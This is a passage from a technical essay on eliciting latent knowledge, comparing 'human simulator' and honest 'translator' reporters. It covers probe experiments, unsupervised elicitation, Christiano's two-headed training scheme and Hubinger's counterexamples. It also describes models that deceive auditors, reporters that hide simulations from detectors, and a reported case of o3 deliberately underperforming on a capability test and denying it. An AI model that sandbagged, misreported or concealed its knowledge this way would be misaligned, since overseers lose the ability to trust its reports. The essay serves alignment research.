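Before looking for the truth, the researchers trained each model to predict the measurements. In the vault dataset, a model with only 350 million parameters did this very well, with an AUROC of 0.97 for individual measurements. The model therefore already had a simulator of the measurements in the same part of the network where the researchers then looked for the truth. Pretraining on human text may similarly provide a simulator of people, on a larger scale.

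The baseline for ELK corresponds to training on the trusted part of the data and hoping that this generalizes to the rest. On the vault programs, four other techniques beat the simple baselines. The second dataset consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and may instead deceive its auditor. When Roger and colleagues applied the baseline by training new probes on the trusted stories, the probes tended to rate faked successes above real ones.

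The stories are also the dataset closest to human simulation. Their measurements were GPT-4's predictions of what the auditor would conclude after looking at the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. Pretraining on text should expose a model to more material resembling an auditor's conclusions than the output of overwritten Python methods. That may have contributed to the wrong generalisation, but the training data could have too, because only 11% of the 3,825 stories were trusted, and those were written in a deliberately simple style. The best technique on the stories learned to look for signs of tampering from cases in which the measurements contradicted one another, but it still performed far worse than a detector trained on the true labels.

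On a third dataset, about whether a program is correct or just passes its tests, no technique closed much of the gap, and the simple baselines did better than the probes. The models predicted even the measurements poorly, so the techniques may have failed more because of the models' limited ability than because of which solution the models learned.

### Leaving the supervisor out

If evaluators' mistakes favour the simulator, developers could try to do without evaluators' labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues do this with *internal coherence maximization* (ICM). In the version for large datasets, the pretrained model first labels all the questions, and the algorithm resolves any contradictions between related answers. The algorithm then divides the questions into groups, trains the model on the labels for all groups but one, and has it relabel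 the remaining group. It does this for every group, then repeats the whole procedure several times. The algorithm keeps labels that the model can predict from the other labels and that don't contradict each other.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory of why ICM and related methods work, and says that they have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. It defines coherence as the joint probability of a model's answers, which makes the most coherent answers those with the shortest description under the pretrained model. For labels *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ on questions *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the length in bits is

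L(*y*) = −Σᵢ log₂ P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ and the earlier questions and labels).

This is close to the conditional description length used to compare the reporters, but applied to their answers instead of their programs. ICM therefore searches for the set of answers with the shortest description given pretraining. No evaluator supplies labels that the simulator could fit better than the translator, but the search still won't necessarily choose the true answers.

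As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model assigns each correct label an average probability of 0.95 after seeing the others. Encoding a hundred correct labels then takes about 7.4 bits. If the model assigns an average probability of 0.97 to labels that match what a typical reader would believe, encoding a hundred of those takes about 4.4 bits, and ICM would select them instead. Farquhar and colleagues' objection to CCS, that truth isn't the only consistent property, also applies to ICM.

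*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* justifies using the pretrained model because it is the best available approximation of the distribution that generated the data. The model was trained on the largest sample, so favouring answers to which it assigns high probability gives the strongest guarantee against overfitting to a few labels. For a language model, though, most of that sample is human writing, including any mistakes that nearly all writers make.

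ICM's check for contradictions can rule out some human errors, since people often hold conflicting beliefs. For example, it would catch a set of labels in which the diamond is both on its pedestal and in the thief's bag. But it would miss the error of an evaluator who watches the undetectable theft, because "Yes, it is there" is consistent with every other answer the evaluator would give about the room.

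## Can training remove the simulator's advantage?

Whether a developer uses better labels or none, the pretrained model of people remains, so a human simulator can still easily reuse it. A developer could instead change how training penalizes each reporter, or try to keep the reporter from using the model of people. Researchers worked out several such proposals on paper in 2021 and 2022 and found counterexamples to most of them.

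### Making the dictionary pay for itself

In 2021, Christiano proposed removing the overlap between the translator's dictionary and the predictor's model of people by reversing the order in which training specifies them. Training would specify the dictionary first and use it to work out much of the model of people, which would leave enough less to specify there to offset the dictionary's own complexity.

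The scheme trains one model with two output heads on a shared world model. The translator head gives the true answer, and the simulator head gives the answer a person would give. The first stage of training determines both heads and part of the world model, but not how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model, requiring the two heads to agree on a set of questions that people have answered correctly.

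An example with invented numbers shows where the saving comes from. Suppose people use four words, each with one of eight possible meanings. Specifying how people use the words takes 12 bits, and so does specifying a dictionary. The rest of the world model takes 20 bits, and the simulator head takes 2.

| Bits for | Simulator alone | Translator alone | Two-stage scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the world model | 20 | 20 | 20 |
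| How people use the words | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Dictionary (translator head) | – | 12 | 12 |
| Simulator head | 2 | – | 2 |
| Total | 34 | 44 | 34 |

People might use the four words in 2¹², or 4,096, ways, and only one makes the heads agree on every question. Once training has fixed the dictionary, the agreement condition determines how people use the words, so this part of the human model takes no further bits. The two-headed model contains a translator but takes no more bits than the simulator alone.

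In Christiano's illustration, the simulator head takes 1,000 bits and the translator head takes 10,000, for a total of 11,000. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible human models uses language the way the translator's dictionary does, the agreement condition saves 10,000 bits, leaving 1,000, the same as for the simulator alone. He expected a tie at best. Training could always satisfy the condition by turning one head into a copy of the other, so the condition can't save more bits than the dictionary takes to specify.

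In a neural network, the weights start at *θ*₀, reach *θ*₁ after the first stage and *θ*₂ after the second. Training maximises

log P(labels | *θ*₂) − ‖*θ*₁ − *θ*₀‖² − ‖*θ*₂ − *θ*₁‖² − λC(*θ*₂) − log ∫ exp(−‖*θ*′ − *θ*₁‖² − λC(*θ*′)) d*θ*′.

C measures how much the heads disagree, and the squared distances penalise changes to the weights. The integral covers every possible outcome of the second stage. It is small when few of those outcomes make the heads agree, and the last term then subtracts a large amount for the bits saved. Computing that amount exactly would require a new optimisation for every value of *θ*₁. Christiano hoped to avoid this by alternating updates to the two sets of weights.

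The scheme comes too late for a model that has already finished pretraining. It reduces the number of bits needed because training specifies the human model after the dictionary. If the human model is already in the weights, the agreement condition can't help specify it. In the small example, the choice is then between a 2-bit simulator head and a 12-bit dictionary, minus any bits of the dictionary that the weights also supply. Developers would have to build the condition into pretraining.

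### More careful labels to break the tie

Since the first step can only produce a tie, Christiano added a second one that uses two kinds of labels. One person produces the quick labels by looking at what is happening and answering. People with AI assistants and many other records produce the careful labels by trying to find out where that person went wrong. The agreement condition covers only questions that the quick labels get right, but the model's answers also have to fit a larger set that adds cases, perhaps a tenth as many, where the careful process caught a mistake. A simulator of the quick labels gets those cases wrong.

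The main remaining alternative to the translator is a simulator of the careful labels. Christiano supposed that the quick simulator takes 1,000 bits, the careful simulator 2,000 and the translator 10,000.

| Head that answers | Other head | Bits for the heads | Saved by agreement | Total beyond the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Quick simulator | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Translator | Careful simulator | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
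| Careful simulator | Translator | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Careful simulator | Careful simulator | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Careful simulator | Quick simulator | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000, by assumption | Over 1,000 |

The translator wins under these assumptions, but Christiano called them "somewhat-heroic". He expected the careful simulator to be longer because the careful process relies on AI systems as large as the one in training, and a system can't easily simulate another of its own size. His biggest concern was that the quick simulator might need similar tricks to run efficiently, which would close the gap.

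A pretrained language model makes the gap look even smaller. A 20-token instruction, or about 310 bits, may be enough to turn a simulation of a hurried viewer into one of a careful investigator. The careful simulator would then take 1,310 bits, and it would beat the translator if its agreement with the quick simulator saved more than 310 bits.

### Where the accounting fails

Evan Hubinger worked on the scheme with Christiano and analyzed it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He began by asking whether the problem was real. If the world model contains people who speak a language, a translator could perhaps get its dictionary from them with almost no added complexity.

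He described two predictors for which this would fail. The first models people as networks of neurons, so nothing in it is easy to identify as the meaning of a word. The second models people's reasoning in words but includes their mistakes. The simplest way to extract the language from those modeled people also copies their mistakes, so the resulting "translator" behaves like a simulator. A model pretrained on text is much more like the second predictor.

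Hubinger then looked for models that would beat the two-headed one by taking fewer bits to specify. The scheme lets a model impose any condition on the second stage using only the few bits needed to state it, and agreement between the heads isn't the only useful condition. A rival could require the world model to predict one part of each training example from the rest, which would determine most of the world model, probably including language, with very few bits. The two-headed model could impose the same condition, but agreement between its heads would then save almost no bits. Hubinger called this problem *dataset conditioning* and thought it was probably the most fatal to the original version.

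Milder conditions cause a similar problem, which he called *composition*. In the small example, suppose a simulator saves 8 bits by requiring its world model to be logically consistent, which brings it down to 26. The two-headed model takes 46 bits before any savings. If it saves 12 through agreement and another 8 through consistency, it also comes to 26. But if the two savings overlap by 5 bits, it comes to 31, which is more than the simulator takes.

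Hubinger would repair dataset conditioning by requiring the heads to agree on every possible input, not just the training data, and having a second network search for disagreements. A rival would then have to specify which inputs are realistic, which could take about as many bits as the world model. However, people don't understand every possible question, so the condition needs a test of which questions a person *should* understand. If the test were whether the person does answer correctly, the condition would be trivial.

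If the test uses the human model, training can produce a model of somebody who understands nothing. Hubinger called this "rocks for brains". The heads' answers never have to match for such a person, so a large share of possible human models satisfy the condition, and satisfying it saves no bits.

Training could also select people whose behaviour prevents difficult cases. For example, specifying that nobody ever chooses to live for a million years would take far fewer bits than specifying what somebody would do after living that long.

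| Problem | Proposed repair | Where Hubinger left it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset conditioning | Require agreement on all inputs | Probably repaired, at the price of the next four problems |
| A rival singles out real data by a cheap mark, such as a cryptographic signature | Hide the training data from the network that searches for disagreements | Repaired on paper, but perhaps impossible to train |
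| No short test of what a person should understand | None | Open, but the likeliest to turn out harmless |
| Rocks for brains | Use a set of basic facts that doesn't depend on the human model | Seemingly fatal without such a set, which he thought might not be hard to find |
| People who avoid difficult cases | Keep training from adjusting the human model to suit the translator head | Partly repaired, by a factor of two |
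| Composition | Impose the conditions in several rounds | Open |
| The human model spreads over both stages | Let the network grow, with a penalty proportional to its size | Open, but it looked fixable |

The last problem comes from penalizing squared changes to the weights. One change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two changes of size 0.5 add only 0.5 in total. The penalty therefore favors splitting the human model between the stages, although the scheme requires all of it to be in the second. People who avoid difficult cases probably affect the original version too, but less severely.

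None of these repairs addresses a difficulty with open-ended questions. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that such questions have many honest answers, so a translator head that had to give the same answer as a person would need to predict that person. Christiano replied that the condition should be weaker, requiring only that the simulator head rate the translator's answer as plausible.

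Christiano and colleagues later generalised the scheme by letting one part of the reporter constrain the rest. If the predictor represents quarks, the reporter might specify diamond as an arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, and training would search for an arrangement that fits. A few such facts could identify diamond in far fewer bits than a full definition. But "whatever a person would take for a diamond" may fit the same facts, and they thought the main difficulty was finding a short specification that excludes it.

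### A reporter that can't represent minds

Other proposals instead try to remove the reporter's model of people. In an entry to ARC's contest, Calvin McCarter suggested making the reporter "mind-blind". A separate model learns to predict how people would answer questions and explain their answers. A detector then tries to reconstruct that model's activations from the reporter's activations. Training rewards the reporter for correct answers and penalises it when the detector succeeds.

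McCarter reasoned that a reporter can easily keep knowledge out of its answers, and that its weights might also show nothing suspicious. He thought it would be harder for the reporter to simulate a person on real inputs without leaving traces in its activations.

The detector would also penalise an honest reporter to some extent. On easy cases, the person's conclusion is true, so activations that represent where the diamond is also reveal what the person will conclude about it. The penalty can favour the honest reporter only if the detector picks up the additional traces that a simulation leaves, such as the steps of the person's reasoning.

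The Alignment Research Center grouped this idea with entries that measured how much a reporter would have to change to predict people well, or that looked for structural similarities between the reporter and a model known to predict people. Its counterexample to all of them was the scrambled simulator described earlier, which can still be shorter than a translator. With the strongest scrambling, developers could do nothing with the program except give it inputs and read its outputs. Many cryptographers think such scrambling is possible, though much weaker scrambling would defeat these entries. Unscrambling the reporter could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, in which case access to it wouldn't help anyone recognise what it does.

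Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, McCarter's penalty creates a particular incentive to produce scrambled code, because it rewards any simulation that the detector fails to recognise.

Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter receives it, keeping enough to answer many questions but too little to reconstruct the footage. Without the footage, it should be harder for a reporter to work out what a viewer would believe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that the compressor could simulate the person instead. It could work out how a person would answer the questions and pass on only those answers, which would discard everything a person couldn't understand and compress the state better than an honest summary. Doing this naively would require going through every possible world, so the counterexample depends on an approximation that takes less computation.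 ARC considered that a further pessimistic assumption and awarded these entries a prize.

### Keeping people out of the predictor

A predictor that has never learned about its evaluators has no model of them to reuse. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued for research on AI systems that don't model people. It distinguishes what people want from the procedures they use to judge it, such as judging by what looks good to them with limited time and information. A human simulator models such a procedure. The essay acknowledges that avoiding human models seems difficult.

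In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano considered withholding facts about people, or only some details of the training process, from a model in the hope that it would fall back on answering honestly. He thought moderate leaks might be harmless, but they would make him quite uncomfortable. He also objected to relying on a fixed set of secrets while AI systems get better at working things out, and compared this reliance to "security through obscurity".

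Christiano's other objection was that the labels used to train a model to answer people's questions already give it enough information to infer how those people see the world. A reporter could then use the observations to fill in that human picture of the world, much as ARC's human simulator does, without having seen any other data about people.

For a language model, whether training can remove the simulator's advantage depends on how much the developers hide. Suppose they remove every document about the labelling process, and connecting the human model to the evaluator then takes 100 million bits instead of a million. In the worked case, the simulator would still be half as long as the translator. To make the translator shorter than the simulator, the developers would also have to keep more than a tenth of the human model out of the weights.

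Nearly all text reflects how its writers think, so filtering out the text that does would probably also remove many of the concepts that shorten the translator. It is easier to keep information about human thinking out of a predictor trained on camera footage, though the SmartVault's predictor would still need to learn about thieves and guards.

### Thinking through a human

Alex Turner took the opposite approach in *ELK Proposal* and put a human model in the middle of the predictor. He assumed that developers have a perfect simulation of the person who labels the data, and that training can't change it. An *encoder* translates the predictor's state into the simulated person's beliefs, and a *decoder* translates the person's conclusions back. If the system has 100 steps to forecast the footage, for example, the predictor might use the first 40, the simulated person the next 20 and the predictor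 the last 40. The encoder then translates the predictor's final state into the person's beliefs, and the reporter reads the answer from them.

The hope is that the person's 20 steps improve the forecast only if the encoder gives them an accurate account of what is happening. To forecast well, the system would then have to learn to translate its computation into human terms. The reporter would only have to learn how a person looks up an answer among their beliefs, which doesn't get harder as the predictor grows.

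An encoder that just gives the person whatever beliefs the evaluator would have makes the forecast worse, because it wastes the person's steps. But the encoder might translate honestly in the middle and simulate the evaluator only at the end. Turner therefore randomly varied when the handover happened and how many of the steps the person got, so that the encoder couldn't distinguish helping with the forecast from preparing an answer. After training, the predictor could use all the steps itself, and the person would only answer questions.

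Hubinger found a counterexample to these precautions. The encoder could show the simulated person what several extra, imaginary cameras would record. In training, these recordings are accurate and help the person think. If a thief's method would fool the imaginary cameras too, the person sees a diamond and the reporter answers "Yes", even though the predictor represents the theft.

Leo Gao pointed out that translation probably takes more computation as the predictor grows, while simulating a person doesn't. The encoder might do better to plant the right answers in the simulated person's memory and use the rest of that memory to store its own work. A commenter under *ELK Proposal* similarly suggested that training might use the person as a "reservoir" of computing power, or have them pick the most realistic of a few clips. Turner agreed that this would happen with the design as it stood. He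 put a 90% probability on every simple design having a counterexample.

Pretraining provides a rough version of the simulated person that Turner assumed. But the models that simulated schoolchildren had far more knowledge than the children did, and an encoder could exploit such extra knowledge by passing on information that no real evaluator would understand.

### A human model of the reporter's own

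Mind-blindness and withheld data both aim to stop reuse. They run into the objection that led Christiano and colleagues to set reuse aside, that a reporter can also learn a human model of its own. A perfect block raises the simulator's length from K(H | *M*) to K(H), the length of a simulator that supplies its own human model, but no further. The translator is then the shorter reporter only if

K(D | *M*) < K(H).

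For a predictor with unfamiliar enough concepts, the inequality fails, and training that favours short descriptions still produces a simulator. The block therefore changes the outcome only when the translator's length lies between the two lengths of the simulator:

K(H | *M*) < K(D | *M*) < K(H).

That rules out these methods as a worst-case solution, but they could still be useful for some models. In the worked case, the simulator takes 1 million bits, the translator takes 200 million, and a simulator that has to build its human model from nothing takes 1,001 million, so a perfect block would make the translator the shorter reporter. On questions that a linear probe can answer, a translator for a text-pretrained model may need only about 33,000 bits, which would make the difference even larger.

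A small fine-tuning set weakens the objection further. Ten thousand yes-or-no labels contain at most 10,000 bits of information. Even if each label were a 20-token sentence, the set would contain only about 3 million bits. A reporter can't learn a billion-bit model of human reasoning from either set, so unless it reuses an existing model, it couldn't become the full simulator that ARC describes. Christiano's worry that a reporter could learn from labels how people see the world applies mainly to much larger sets.

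But a reporter can get the easy cases right without a full model of a human. It could learn to answer "Yes" if the forecast footage shows a diamond on the pedestal and nothing obviously suspicious. Pretraining supplies the concepts for this rule too, and the rule might take even fewer bits than the probe. Neither a mind-blindness penalty nor a filter for text about evaluators would remove it, because it doesn't represent anybody's mind. It still gives the wrong answer when the theft is undetectable.

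A block also has to disable the model of people while preserving everything else the reporter needs. A developer needs few labels only because fine-tuning reuses what the model learned in pretraining. Steele and colleagues stopped one model from reporting characters' stated beliefs by removing its belief router, so a precise block may be feasible in simple cases. No comparable removal would stop a model from judging a scene by its visible evidence alone, because an honest reporter has to do the same when the predictor has no other information.

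### Looking for contradictions

Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing answers that look reasonable individually but form a suspicious pattern together. This was meant to stop independent simulation without relying on simplicity.

Their example involves a thief who takes the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. Across all cases, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the theft and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in memory. The predictor represents this as a step towards tampering and gives tampering a 49% probability in these cases. A person can notice the memory accesses but doesn't understand them, so they still give tampering a 1% probability.

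The footage shows a safe diamond in about half of these cases. A human simulator interprets each one using the person's model, in which a successful defence and tampering are equally likely. Overall, it gives each a probability of about 25%, but gives both together well under 1%. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives 49% for tampering, 1% for a successful defence and 0.5% for both, which is consistent with independence. A penalty on unexplained negative correlations would therefore favour the translator.

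A reporter could avoid the penalty by adjusting its simulated answers to hide such patterns. To adjust them in the right direction, it needs information about where the person's model is wrong, and getting that information by running the predictor on many inputs could take more computation than translating. But a model only twice as large as the person's might expose many of the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times as large as the person's model, running this intermediate model takes comparatively little computation.

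Christiano and colleagues called their general case against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and thought some check might still give translation a large computational advantage. With a language model, however, pretraining may provide the intermediate model, because the weights contain the knowledge of many experts who would notice what the evaluator misses.

### Training models to report what they know

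More recent experiments test whether researchers can get a language model to reveal something it knows. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* (2025) defines secret knowledge as knowledge that a model has but doesn't state by default, and provides a testbed for methods of finding it. One of its motivating examples is OpenAI's o3, which deliberately underperformed on a fictional test of dangerous capabilities and denied this when asked.

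A model of this kind withholds an answer it could give. A human simulator instead computes the evaluator's answer and may never translate its own knowledge into words. Training a model to stop concealing things, as Wang and colleagues did with their general anti-deception data, could therefore correct o3's behaviour without changing a simulator.

Researchers could still test the proposals above directly on models with planted knowledge, because they would know the right answer, as with the secret word that Cywiński and colleagues trained into a model. They could plant facts that conflict with what the visible evidence suggests, fine-tune the model only on questions where the facts and the evidence agree, and then ask about the conflicts. Running the experiment with and without a block on the model of people would show whether the block changes which reporter training produces.
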